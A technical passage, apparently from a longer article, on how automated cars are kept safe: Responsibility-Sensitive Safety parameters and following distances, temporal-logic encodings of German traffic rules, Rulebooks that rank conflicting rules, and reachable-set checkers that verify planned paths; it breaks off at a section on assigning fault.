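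RSS allows for *reasonably foreseeable behaviour*, a concept that the engineering body IEEE also uses in its *Overview of P2846* (2022) for its standard on driving assumptions. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a driver who does not expect the car ahead to brake like a racing car. The guarantee applies only while nobody exceeds the chosen limits, though exceeding them does not necessarily cause a crash. Suppose the rear car keeps the 61.6 metres calculated for a front car braking at 8 m/s², but the front car brakes at 10 m/s². If the rear car accelerates until it responds and then brakes at only 4 m/s², it hits the stationary front car at about 28 km/h. Braking at 5 m/s² instead would stop it in time.

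The remaining option is to assume a probability distribution over others' behaviour, which takes advantage of how rarely the worst cases coincide. If the rear car holds its speed until it responds and then brakes as hard as the front car, 12.5 metres are enough. A planner that weighs each case by its probability can follow more closely, but it can guarantee only a low rate of collisions, and only if the distribution is right. The rare extremes matter most, and measuring them takes enormous amounts of data, as with proof by mileage. A single record also can't refute the assumption, because one stop at 11 m/s² is compatible with a claim that such stops happen once in a million.

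Koopman and colleagues refuse to put probability distributions into the RSS formulas because doing so could destroy much of the benefit of provability. They also criticize choosing a limit that holds only most of the time and treating it as the worst case, which they think hides the problem.

### What each setting costs in traffic

The table shows variations on the example of two cars at 25 m/s. The last column assumes every car is five metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

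| Front car's maximum braking | Response time | Safe distance | Time gap | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 0.5 s | 48.6 m | 1.9 s | 1,680 |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 s | 61.6 m | 2.5 s | 1,350 |
| 10 m/s² | 0.5 s | 69.4 m | 2.8 s | 1,210 |
| Unlimited | 0.5 s | 100.7 m | 4.0 s | 850 |
| 8 m/s² | 1.5 s | 110.6 m | 4.4 s | 780 |

For comparison, drivers in Germany are usually advised to keep a gap in metres of half their speed in km/h. At 90 km/h that is 45 metres, which allows 1,800 cars per hour. Even the most permissive setting in the table would allow fewer.

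As the assumed limit on the front car's braking rises, each further increase adds less to the required following distance. Raising the limit from 6 to 8 m/s² adds 13 metres, and raising it from 8 to 10 adds about 8. Removing the limit of 8 altogether adds 39 metres, the distance the front car would have needed to stop, and no assumption about its brakes can add more than that. The distance added by a longer response time has no such maximum. A car that takes 1.5 seconds to respond needs more room than one that responds in half a second and allows for the car ahead stopping instantly. A developer who can save that second could therefore drop the braking assumption entirely and still follow more closely.

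Intel's suggested starting values are more cautious than the example. With a response time of one second and acceleration of up to 3.5 m/s² during that time, the safe distance at 25 m/s is 89 metres. With the two seconds Intel allows a human driver, it is 146 metres. In town, at 50 km/h with a two-second response, allowing for 4 m/s² of acceleration doubles the distance from about 40 to about 80 metres, whereas German drivers are used to 25. Intel suggests assuming in the calculation that no car accelerates past the speed limit.

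### Where the numbers come from

Several of the published values are conventions. Intel traces the 4 and 8 m/s² for braking to a rule of thumb in German driving schools. The sideways limits of 0.2 and 0.8 m/s² come from the width of a lane. A car two metres wide in the middle of a three-metre lane has half a metre on each side. If it accelerates sideways at 0.2 m/s² for two seconds and then slows its sideways motion at 0.8 m/s², it covers exactly half a metre, so cars in neighbouring lanes can pass each other without either having to respond. Intel's engineers derived these limits from the traffic that the rule had to permit, not from measurements of how sharply people swerve.

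Friction and reaction times have a firmer basis. Althoff and Lösch, in *Can Automated Road Vehicles Harmonize with Traffic Flow*, use a friction coefficient of 0.82 for a good dry road, which allows braking at about 8 m/s². They cite studies in which most people react in about a second. Full braking takes longer because many drivers press the pedal too gently at first. One study measured averages of 2.2 seconds in a simulator and 2.3 on a test track. They use two seconds for people. They knew of no study of automated cars, so they chose 0.3 seconds from their own experience. In the RSS formula, using Intel's one second instead of 0.3 adds 33 metres to the safe distance at 25 m/s.

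Estimates of how hard people brake in real traffic depend on how the traffic was recorded. In *Traffic and Safety Rule Compliance of Humans in Diverse Driving Situations*, Kurenkov, Marvi and colleagues (2024) counted the road users that braked or accelerated at more than 6 m/s² in four driving datasets. The share was 0.00 per cent in the dataset filmed by drones, and 1.3, 9.6 and 11.7 per cent in the training data of the three recorded by sensors on cars.

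Drivers probably do not differ that much. One of the car-based collections also contains speeds of almost 100 m/s, which the researchers attribute to noise. Calculating acceleration from positions magnifies small errors. At ten frames per second, misplacing a car by five centimetres in a single frame can change its apparent acceleration by 10 m/s², more than the whole range under discussion. The cleaner drone data cannot establish the maximum either, because 66 hours of city traffic contain few emergencies, when people brake hardest.

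### How closely people follow

Althoff and Lösch measured how often people keep a safe distance, using video recordings of about 8,500 vehicles on a boulevard and a highway in the United States in June 2005. At each tenth of a second, they calculated whether the following car could have stopped in time if the one ahead had braked fully. With a human response time of two seconds, the gap was too short in 52 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 61 per cent on the highway. If automated cars with a response time of 0.3 seconds had driven in the same way, those shares would have been 3 and 1 per cent. Althoff and Lösch conclude that automated cars can keep a safe distance without disturbing the traffic.

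This conclusion depends on both cars braking at 8 m/s². The formula behind it then requires a gap of only 7.5 metres at 25 m/s. With the same response time, RSS requires 52 metres if the follower may accelerate at 3 m/s² before it responds and can be relied on to brake at only 4 m/s². Under those settings, far more of the recorded gaps would be too short.

Drivers on German motorways often follow more closely than such a rule allows. For *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), UDV, the German insurers' accident research body, filmed traffic with drones at accident black spots and comparison sites. In the left lane of three-lane carriageways, 43 per cent of gaps at the black spots and 52 per cent at the comparison sites were under two seconds. On two-lane carriageways, over 60 per cent were under two seconds and 28 per cent were under one second. At 25 m/s or more, every driver with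 a gap under two seconds would be breaking the RSS rule, even if they reacted as fast as the machine in the example.

The lower share at the black spots suggests that the number of short gaps may not be a reliable measure of danger. Still, following too closely accounted for about 30 per cent of the driving errors recorded in motorway injury accidents in Germany in 2022.

Bogdoll and colleagues report better behaviour in the Waymo recordings, where over half of drivers strictly kept a three-second gap. But their score counts a driver with nobody close ahead as fully compliant, so it overstates how well drivers keep the gap when following someone.

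The effect RSS would have on traffic depends on how engineers build it into the car. In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022) added RSS to two car-following controllers and tested them on 6,146 situations from Shanghai freeways, including 223 near-crashes. They found the original rule too conservative. Their modified version replaces the maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration a moment earlier, if positive, and adds a gap for when the cars are stationary. It produced higher average speeds and shorter gaps. RSS also reduced the severity of at least 80 per cent of the near-crashes. For most of them, one modified controller raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds.

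With Intel's settings, the required distance at 25 m/s would be 25 metres shorter if the formula left out acceleration for a car holding its speed. Intel considered and rejected a similar shortcut based on the car's planned motion. A car can speed up unintentionally, for example when going downhill, and if the formula became law, the car would have to keep the full distance regardless of its plan.

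### Slopes, ice and unknown brakes

Koopman and colleagues accept the physics of RSS, after correcting its formula, but doubt that a car can know the values the formula needs. The car must have an upper limit on the front car's braking and a lower limit on its own. Slopes, bends and overheated brakes affect both, and the front car's braking also depends on which tyres its owner bought, their pressure and the strength of the driver's leg. A weather report gives only average conditions, while stopping depends on the few patches of road under the tyres. In one of their examples, the front car brakes on a cleared track through snow while the follower, slightly to one side, brakes on ice. Sensors cannot remove this uncertainty, because any series of readings has some small chance of being badly wrong.

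On an ordinary road, the objection is weaker than it looks. The 61.6 metres require the rear car to brake at 4 m/s², about half of what a dry road allows, so a car in good condition can lose a good deal of grip and still brake that hard. Althoff and Lösch also cite evidence that grip varies only slightly between makes of tyre on the same road in the same weather, which reduces the uncertainty about the car in front.

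No single setting works for both normal and icy roads. In Koopman and colleagues' table of distances at 25 m/s, a car that can brake at 0.6 g (about 6 m/s²) needs 40.5 metres behind a front car that can brake at up to 1 g. If ice limits the rear car to 0.05 g, it needs 695 metres.

Koopman and colleagues propose a design based on the idea of using separate values for different road conditions. They divide the conditions in which a car operates into many small regions, such as flat dry tarmac or an icy hill, and prove safety in each one using the worst case for that region. A separate mechanism estimates which region the car is in by starting from prior probabilities and updating them. For example, a ball rolling into the street raises the estimated chance that a child will follow, so the car slows down. The proof is certain within each region, and the only uncertainty is whether the car has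 identified the region correctly. They concede that this might seem only to move the uncertainty elsewhere, but they think it makes the uncertainty easier to handle. They leave the mathematics of switching between regions for later work.

The design is most vulnerable when the car has to switch assumptions. A car following at 40.5 metres that detects ice only once it is driving on it is about 650 metres too close and cannot restore the distance in time, so it has to switch before it reaches the ice. Koopman and colleagues suggest switching ahead of bridges in near-freezing weather, which means driving very cautiously over many bridges that turn out to be dry.

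*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which formally verifies a version of RSS, adds programs that check during the drive whether the proof still applies. Such a monitor can detect and record that an assumption failed when the front car braked at 9 m/s², but by then it is too late for the car behind to leave a longer gap.

### Who should set the values

A parameter determines who bears a risk and who is burdened by reducing it. If cars must allow for very hard braking ahead, everyone spends longer on the road. If they don't have to, the people in the braking car and the one behind it bear the risk. Likewise, if a car may assume that no hidden pedestrian will step out, motorists save time and pedestrians bear the risk.

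The limits can also differ between the parties. Leung and colleagues illustrate this with a car merging into an occupied lane. They assume less steering and acceleration from the car already in the lane, so it is expected to do less to avoid a collision. They cap the merging car's speed but leave it full control. This changes the shape of the calculated danger zone, and the merging car has to leave enough room in front of the faster car. They note that there is no general agreement on how to choose such assumptions.

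So far engineers, who know the machines best, have supplied the working values. Intel lists its values in a configuration file and calls them suggestions open for discussion. But a developer benefits from permissive values, which let its cars drive faster and more smoothly, while other road users bear part of the added risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave the values to regulators because the values define what a driver may assume about everybody else. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model* similarly presents RSS as a starting point for a debate among manufacturers, regulators and the public.

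Another option is to follow local custom. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* describes the parameters as a "culturally sensitive balance" between safety and usefulness. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) uses optimisation to fit them to driving data and evaluates the result on data from Los Angeles. In IAM's Arizona project *Naturalistic Driving Behavior*, researchers look for the most representative values in existing US driving data. Mobileye, which designed the model, is a member of IAM, the body that is choosing the model's values.

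How people usually drive is a reasonable guide to what an automated car should expect from other drivers, but a poor one to how it should drive itself. Driving data can show how hard people brake, but not how much risk they are entitled to impose on others. For example, a representative gap in the left lane of a two-lane German motorway would be under two seconds, and often shorter than the recommended 1.8.

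Road users have to share the same values, whoever chooses them. Intel applies the same acceleration limits to its own car as to all others, even when the car's planned acceleration is well within them. Other cars have no access to its plans, so if it used a smaller allowance for itself, it could enter the space they need to be safe. One manufacturer therefore cannot set the values alone, however good its data.

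### When others adapt

Using measured values assumes that other people's behaviour is fixed, but it depends partly on how the automated car drives. If the car keeps a long gap, another driver may move into it. The car then slows down to restore the gap, and the next driver moves in. Some people therefore recommend deliberately following too closely.

In Althoff and Lösch's recordings, a merging car left the human driver behind it with an unsafe gap in 48 per cent of cases on the boulevard and 79 per cent on the highway. With a machine's response time, the shares would have been 11 and 14 per cent. A fair number of drivers merged into gaps already too short, so following more closely does not reliably keep them out. However, these drivers were cutting in front of other people, and recordings from 2005 cannot show whether they would do it more often in front of a car that they knew would always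 give way.

Let A be the behaviour that everyone assumes of others, and let B(A) be the behaviour that results when everyone relies on A. The assumption is consistent if B(A) lies within A. RSS meets this condition for cars in a lane, because a car that responds properly can brake at between 4 and 8 m/s², and the car behind has allowed for that. Limits of 4 and 6 or of 4 and 10 would also meet it, so consistency alone does not determine the values.

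It also does not determine who goes first. When two cars reach a junction without priority rules, they may collide if each assumes that the other will give way, and both may wait if each assumes that the other will not. Either car going first would be consistent, so a convention must decide which one does.

A regulator could try to make an assumption true by enforcing it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest in *Vision Zero* that whole regions could require RSS in every vehicle. Enforcing the braking limit would mean preventing cars from braking harder than 8 m/s², which Intel doubts people would tolerate. From 25 m/s, a car that can brake at 12 m/s² stops in 26 metres after the brakes take hold, while one limited to 8 m/s² needs 39 metres. The restriction would protect the car behind but endanger anyone standing in the road ahead. Koopman and colleagues also warn that too strict a limit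 would cause more crashes of other kinds.

Updating the values from new data creates another feedback loop. If pedestrians learn that automated cars always stop for them, more of them may step out. Later recordings would then make stepping out look more foreseeable, so the cars would have to slow down further, which would make stepping out even safer. If the law fixed the values, the cars would stop adjusting, but pedestrians could still learn that the cars stop for them and step out more often.

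## Writing rules in logic, ranking them and checking a planned action

Even after people agree on what a car may assume about others, they still have to write rules that software can check. The principles in RSS were written with a formula in mind. But a car must also obey the traffic law of the country it drives in, which legislators wrote for people, who have a rough idea of what "suddenly" or "without reason" means.

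### From a sentence of law to a formula

Researchers who formalise traffic law often use *temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" and "at some time in the past" to ordinary logic. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) points out that traffic rules mostly need "always", because drivers have to obey them throughout the journey. Linear temporal logic, the simplest version, can express the order of events but not how long they last. Metric temporal logic attaches time intervals to the operators, so it can express "within the last three seconds".

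*Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, uses the metric version for German motorways. The researchers belong to Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which has done much of the work in this area. They first collected the statute, the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They then rewrote each rule in precise ordinary language so that lawyers could still check it. Finally, they defined *predicates*, conditions that are either true or false at a given moment, such as "in the same lane", and joined them into a formula.

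Their rule on following distance comes from section 4(1) of the German Road Traffic Regulation. In the ordinary-language version, a car must keep a safe distance from any vehicle ahead in its lane. If another vehicle cuts in and makes the gap too short, the car must restore the gap within a set time after the cut-in began. With their value of three seconds, the formula is

$$G\big(\text{same lane} \land \text{in front} \land \lnot O_{[0,3]}(\text{cut-in} \land P\,\lnot\,\text{cut-in}) \Rightarrow \text{safe distance}\big).$$

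G means "at every moment", O with the interval means "at least once in the last three seconds", and P means "at the previous moment". The expression in the inner brackets is true at the moment a cut-in starts, when the other vehicle is cutting in but was not doing so just before.

| Part of the rule | What the formula tests | What people had to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Same lane | The two vehicles occupy at least one lane in common | That touching a lane counts as being in it |
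| In front | The other vehicle's rear is ahead of the car's front | Nothing of substance |
| No recent cut-in | The other vehicle did not start cutting in during the last three seconds | The three seconds, and what counts as cutting in |
| Safe distance | The gap exceeds the difference between the two stopping distances | A reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and braking of 10 m/s² for the car and 10.5 m/s² for the vehicle ahead |

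The values chosen matter more than the logic. When both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, these values require a gap of 9 metres, compared with 61.6 metres in the earlier RSS example, yet the formula would have the same form with either set.

The formula is also weaker than the sentence it translates. For three seconds after a cut-in, it requires nothing of the car behind, which could even accelerate towards the vehicle that has just moved in, as long as the gap is long enough when the three seconds end. The definition of a cut-in is too broad, because it covers any vehicle that straddles the car's lane and another one and points even slightly towards the car's lane. If a vehicle drives along the line between the lanes and a noisy sensor's reading of its angle keeps changing, each change can start another three seconds of exemption.

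The same section of the regulation restricts braking, but leaves much more for people to decide. Maierhofer and colleagues forbid "unnecessary" braking, which they define by a threshold of 2 m/s². A car with no vehicle ahead in its lane may not brake harder than that. A car with a safe gap may not brake more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle in front. If the gap is too short, the rule does not limit the car's braking, so it does not contradict the rule on distance.

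Whether braking is necessary depends on the reason for it, but the predicate considers only other vehicles. Someone who brakes firmly for a deer on an empty motorway therefore breaks the rule. The researchers could add animals, fallen cargo and smoke as good reasons, but a person has to think of each one.

The group checked how the rules fit real driving by applying them to recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, nearly all from a drone dataset of German motorways. About 63 per cent kept the safe distance, 78 per cent kept to the speed limits and 95 per cent avoided unnecessary braking, while 37 per cent obeyed every rule tested. Being too close at any point fails the whole recording, which helps explain the low figure for distance. The required distance also varies with speed, so 9 metres can be enough in some cases, but a driver who closes in at 35 m/s on a vehicle doing 25 m/s needs 42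 metres.

Rules for junctions are harder to formalize. In *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff turn road signs into priority numbers. Driving straight ahead on a priority road scores 5, an approach without a sign scores 3, a give-way sign 2 and a stop sign 1, and the vehicle with the higher number goes first. The formulas leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and police officers' hand signals, and they assume that the car has a clear view. Maierhofer and colleagues object that RSS has no legal basis because it does not derive from national law. The objection is fair, but RSS does address pedestrians stepping into the road, which these formulas do not.

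Leung and colleagues note that shipping and aviation have universally agreed safety rules, whereas road traffic does not. Researchers have also put some of the marine rules into temporal logic. But the agreed wording can still be vague. A vessel that must give way has to take "early and substantial action", so a checker still needs thresholds for "early" in minutes and "substantial" in degrees.

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive formal set of traffic rules in the literature. Researchers have since tried to speed up the translation of written rules into logic. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) converts written traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language, and cites several projects in which large language models write the formulas. Faster translation still requires a source for numerical values such as the three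 seconds and the 2 m/s².

### Ranking rules that conflict

Suppose a cyclist falls in front of a car, too close for the car to stop. The car can steer around the cyclist only by crossing a solid line. If the traffic rules are formulas that must all be true, every available plan fails, and a checker that outputs only "yes" or "no" provides no basis for choosing between the plans.

One remedy is to write exceptions into the rules, as with the cut-in. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) describes listing every combination of conflicting rules in advance as cumbersome and often intractable. The alternative is to rank the rules and have the car compute the least bad plan when they conflict.

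Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, developed a way to specify behavior with rules at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule is a function that scores every possible course of events, with zero for full compliance and higher scores for worse violations. If a speed rule gives 0 for compliance and 1 for any breach, a car that has to exceed the limit for one second can keep speeding without worsening its score. Censi and colleagues therefore suggest scoring how long the car was too fast, or multiplying that time by the excess speed. For collisions with people, they suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies.

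A *Rulebook* is a finite set of such rules with a *preorder*, a ranking in which two rules may be tied or not compared at all. The ranking of rules determines a ranking of plans. Plan x is at least as good as plan y if, for every rule on which x scores worse, x scores better on some higher-ranked rule.

A Rulebook for the fallen cyclist case might have three rules. "Do not hit anyone" ranks above "leave enough room when passing" and "do not cross a solid line", and the Rulebook does not rank those two against each other.

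| Plan | Hits the cyclist | Passes too close | Crosses the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in a straight line | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past inside the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swing out across the line | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Squeezing past beats braking because it does better on the top rule, against hitting people, and no worse on the others. Swinging out also beats braking, because doing better on that rule outweighs doing worse on the lower-ranked solid line rule. The Rulebook ranks neither squeezing past nor swinging out above the other. Each does worse than the other on one rule, and they do equally well on the only rule ranked above those two. Swinging out would win if passing room ranked above the solid line, and squeezing past would win if the order were reversed.

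Censi and colleagues consider such gaps useful, because a specification should leave developers free to choose details that do not matter. Ideally, they write, national regulation based on public debate would set the priorities, and developers would set the remaining ones so that every plan could be compared. In the example, a company would decide whether its cars brush past people lying in the road, unless a regulator noticed the gap and decided first.

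The paper proves that adding a missing priority, merging rules of equal rank, or adding a new rule at the bottom never reverses a strict preference already in the Rulebook. This lets a country add local rules to an international base. The proof does not cover inserting a forgotten rule near the top, where forgotten safety rules will usually belong.

A strict ranking can also be harsher than intended. In another of the paper's examples, the car would hit an oncoming vehicle if it swung out around an obstacle. The Rulebook ranks avoiding collisions that are the car's fault above avoiding collisions that others cause, so the car stays in its lane and hits the obstacle. That seems reasonable if the obstacle is a crate, but the ranking would require the same choice if it were a person, because the car must accept any amount of harm for which it is not at fault to avoid the slightest amount for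 which it is.

Halder and colleagues rank every rule so that any two plans can be compared. The car compares two plans on the top rule and moves down the list only if they tie. Applied strictly, this lets a tiny difference on one rule outweigh a large difference on a lower one. A plan with violations of 3.005 on the higher rule and 100 on the lower beats one with 3.006 and 2, although hardly anyone would choose it. The researchers therefore sort violations into bands. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 km/h and by 1 km/h might fall in the same band, while 10 km/h would fall in a worse one.

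They illustrate this with a broken-down vehicle that blocks the lane, ranking collision avoidance first, progress second and lane keeping third. The bands let them combine the three results into one number without losing the order:

$$s = 32c + 4p + l,$$

where c, p and l are the band numbers for collision, lack of progress and leaving the lane. The lane score never exceeds 3 and the progress score never exceeds 6, so no amount of trouble on a lower rule can outweigh one step on a higher rule. A plan that briefly leaves the lane to pass the vehicle scores 5. A plan that stays in the lane and makes little progress scores 20, and one that collides scores 48.

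The bands can reverse the ranking of two plans. In the example, one plan makes slightly more progress than the other but strays further from the lane rule. An exact comparison ranks this plan higher, while the banded comparison treats the progress as equal and ranks the other plan higher. Narrower bands reduced such discrepancies in 10,000 random test problems, although very narrow bands would presumably bring back the oversensitivity that the bands were meant to fix. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) extends ranking to situations with several agents, using games in which each player has a partial order over outcomes. It draws on both road and marine rules.

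Because such a plan deliberately breaks a rule, Halder and colleagues want a human safety operator or an automatic verifier to approve it before the car acts. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision.

### Checking a plan before driving it

An ordinary planner chooses a comfortable path by predicting what others will most likely do. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, add a layer that lets the car drive only what it has verified. Several times a second, the car goes through these steps:

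1. The planner proposes a path.
2. For each nearby road user, a prediction program computes the *reachable set*, meaning every place that road user could occupy at each future moment under the assumptions.
3. The checker finds the last moment at which the car could still escape a collision if it followed the proposed path until then.
4. From that moment, it plans a fail-safe manoeuvre that avoids every reachable set. It tries braking first and swerves only if braking is not enough. The manoeuvre must end in a state that the car can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still where stopping is allowed.
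5. If the checker finds such a manoeuvre, the car may drive the first part of the proposed path, with the new manoeuvre in reserve. If not, the car keeps to the last verified plan, including its fail-safe ending.

The guarantee follows by induction, as in RSS. The car starts at a standstill, which is safe. At every later step it either has a new verified plan or still has the old one, which was safe against everything other road users were allowed to do. The car can return to normal driving as soon as it verifies a new path.

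Reachable sets grow quickly over time. Suppose a car is moving at 10 m/s, can accelerate or brake at 5 m/s², and never exceeds 15 m/s. After one second it could be anywhere from 7.5 to 12.5 metres further on. After five seconds it could be anywhere from 10 metres further on, if it braked to a halt, to 72.5 metres. If the car can also steer, the set gets wider too.

Pek and Althoff include only legal movements to keep the sets manageable, though their predictor adjusts when it detects a rule violation. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) describes the usual method, computing everywhere the other car could physically reach and then removing the regions where it would be breaking a rule. The paper's own method removes more because it discards whole illegal movements rather than only illegal places. This gives the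 car more room to plan without weakening the guarantee, because the remaining set still contains all legal behaviour.

Pek and Althoff criticise RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules, which they may not do. Their own guarantee has much the same weakness, since it depends on other people following the law. In their test drives, they also assume that pedestrians move no faster than 2 m/s. A child running at 10 km/h (about 2.8 m/s) could leave the area that the program had treated as reachable.

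### What the checker did in tests

Pek and Althoff carried out 127 driving experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car stayed safe in all of them. In one, they replaced the normal planner with a deliberately bad one that picked random speeds and wove from side to side. The BMW accelerated towards a foam dummy car, reaching about 10 m/s without reacting to it. Seven seconds in, the checker switched to the fail-safe manoeuvre, and the BMW stopped directly in front of the dummy. In another experiment, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the hard shoulder. In a third, it swerved around a foam pedestrian.

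These were simple scenes that the researchers had designed. To find out how often the checker would interfere in ordinary traffic, they recorded four drives on a 17-kilometre route near Munich in March 2019. A person drove, and the researchers later ran the checker on the recordings, treating the driver's current steering and speed as the proposed plan. They reported the drive with the most interventions. Of the 6,157 checks, 101 failed, and in those cases the car would have carried out a fail-safe manoeuvre. If the checks were evenly spaced, the failed ones covered about 23 seconds of a 23-minute drive.

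The researchers examined each of the 101 cases by hand. Their percentages correspond to the following counts:

| Cause | Cases | Their verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Justified |
| Uncertain picture of the surroundings | 18 | Justified |
| Pedestrian suddenly entering the road | 3 | Justified |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 33 | False alarm |
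| Failure of the optimisation software | 14 | False alarm |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area to park | 7 | False alarm |

False alarms therefore made up slightly more than half of the 101 interventions. A passenger might well also count as false alarms the 18 cases in which the car would have braked because it was unsure what was there. That would leave 29 interventions that responded to something visibly wrong on the road. The false alarms would have been mild, however. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30 per cent.

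The recordings cannot show whether the manoeuvres would have prevented accidents, because the car never carried them out. But they make it hard to argue that a checker based on reachable sets would leave a car unable to move in town. Most of the false alarms also have an obvious remedy. The largest group arose because the program had no information about right of way, so it assumed an oncoming car could turn across the BMW's path.

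Later work has applied the same design to planners that are harder to trust. In *SanDRA* (2025), a large language model makes the driving decisions, and a separate program checks them with reachable sets and formal traffic rules, including the safe-distance rule from the motorway set. The traffic rules were kept out of the model's prompt out of concern that the model might interpret them ambiguously. Because the checker examines only the plan, it gives the same protection whether the plan came from a language model, a conventional program or a random generator.

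*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) applies the idea to roads where something blocks the car's view. The car generates many possible plans, including "hopeful" ones that assume the hidden area is clear. It follows a hopeful plan only if it would still have a safe fallback at the next step, whatever the hidden area turned out to contain. Otherwise it takes the fallback it already has.

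### Caution, computing time and blind sensors

Gentler braking makes a fail-safe manoeuvre more comfortable, but it also makes the checker reject more plans. A car travelling at 14 m/s needs 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s², and 7 seconds at 2 m/s². The longer the stop takes, the further ahead the checker must predict, and the more road the reachable sets cover. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) settles on 4 m/s² as a compromise, which gives passengers fewer but rougher interventions than gentler braking would.

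Designers can also shrink the reachable sets by assuming that other road users obey more traffic laws, as with right of way. Each added assumption removes some false alarms but leaves the car less prepared for people who break that law. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), the car instead learns the reachable sets as it drives. This could help when another driver is steady, but a set learned from steady driving may be too small when that driver panics.

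Computing time is a manageable problem. In the Munich recordings, prediction took 20 milliseconds on average and planning the fail-safe manoeuvre took 16, during which a car at 14 m/s travels half a metre. Computing time varies with the number of road users nearby. Gruber and Althoff's *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* handles this by starting with a coarse prediction that overstates what others can do. This gives a quick, cautious answer, which the program refines if there is time left. In this design, a slow computer makes the ride jerkier but no less safe, because the car can continue with the last plan it verified if a new answer comes late.

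Perception errors are worse, because they affect the facts from which the checker starts. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* states that its guarantee assumes the car begins in a safe state and the computed sets contain at least everything that other road users could do. If the sensors misjudge a cyclist's position by half a metre, the program can allow for this by enlarging the set. If they miss the cyclist altogether, it has no set to enlarge, and the checker will approve a path straight through the cyclist's position. Pek and Althoff assume that the car detects every obstacle as soon as it comes into view.

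The opposite mistake is less serious. If the sensors detect a cyclist who does not exist, the car brakes unnecessarily. Developers can therefore make the car safer by having it react to doubtful detections, although this will also cause more cases like the 18 in the Munich recordings. The proof still does not cover perception, so somebody has to measure how often the sensors miss people. As with any other test, the result will be a rate with some uncertainty.

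### What a machine-checked proof covers

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues wrote traffic rules in an abstract form, replaced each vague term, such as "safe distance", with a precise condition, and used Isabelle to check the replacement. Isabelle is a *proof assistant*, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. They then used it to generate the monitoring code from the verified definitions.

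This guards against errors such as the missing condition in the original RSS distance formula. Programmers also make mistakes when they turn a correct formula into code, and generating the code automatically avoids most of them.

The proof shows that the code matches the definitions. It does not show that the definitions match the statute, so it cannot establish that 0.3 seconds is a fair reaction time or that German courts would accept the definition of a cut-in. It also does not cover physical conditions on the road, where the sensors may be wrong and the brakes may be wet. Like the RSS proofs, it holds only within its assumptions.

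Mistakes in the definitions are the most awkward, because a proof assistant will then prove things about the wrong rule. The motorway rule against unnecessary braking contains one. Its printed definition has the form "if the car is slowing down, then it is braking too hard for the situation". In logic, an "if … then" statement counts as true whenever the "if" part is false, so any car that is not slowing down, such as one cruising at a steady speed, meets the definition of unnecessary braking and breaks the rule. The researchers' software presumably used "and" in place of "if … then", since 95 per cent of the recorded vehicles passed.

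Isabelle would accept the printed definition because it is well formed. A lawyer reading the ordinary-language version would not find the mistake either, because that version doesn't contain it. Lawyers could in principle read the formulas, but Halder and colleagues cite user studies that cast doubt on how well people understand rules written in signal temporal logic, which is closely related to metric temporal logic. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* criticises earlier formalisations, including the motorway set, for providing too little verification of the rules themselves. Testing the definition on one car driving alone on the motorway at a constant speed would have been enough to reveal the mistake.

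## Assigning fault when someone deviates

The proof that no collisions occur holds only if everyone in traffic complies. When someone deviates and a crash follows, investigators need a way to decide who was at fault. Researchers have proposed several formal methods, but their results for the same rear-end collision range from assigning all the fault to the front car to assigning it all to the rear car.

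### One collision

The two cars from the earlier example are travelling at 25 m/s, with the safe distance of 61.6 metres between them. The front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than the 8 m/s² that the rear car may assume. The rear car does only what the basic rule requires. It accelerates at 3 m/s² during its half-second response time and then brakes at 4 m/s².

The front car stops 92.8 metres beyond the rear car's starting point. The outcome then depends on how the rear car drives.

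| Rear car's conduct | Distance it needs to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerates, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 100.7 m | Hits the stationary front car at about 28 km/h |
| Holds its speed, then brakes at 4 m/s² | 90.6 m | Stops 2.2 m short |
| Accelerates, then brakes at 5 m/s² | 83.1 m | Stops 9.7 m short |
| Accelerates, then brakes at 8 m/s² | 56.8 m | Stops 36 m short |

If the front car had braked at 8 m/s², even the least careful of these rear cars would have stopped just behind it. The crash therefore required the front car's hard braking, as well as the rear car's burst of acceleration and gentle braking.

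### Breach of the rule

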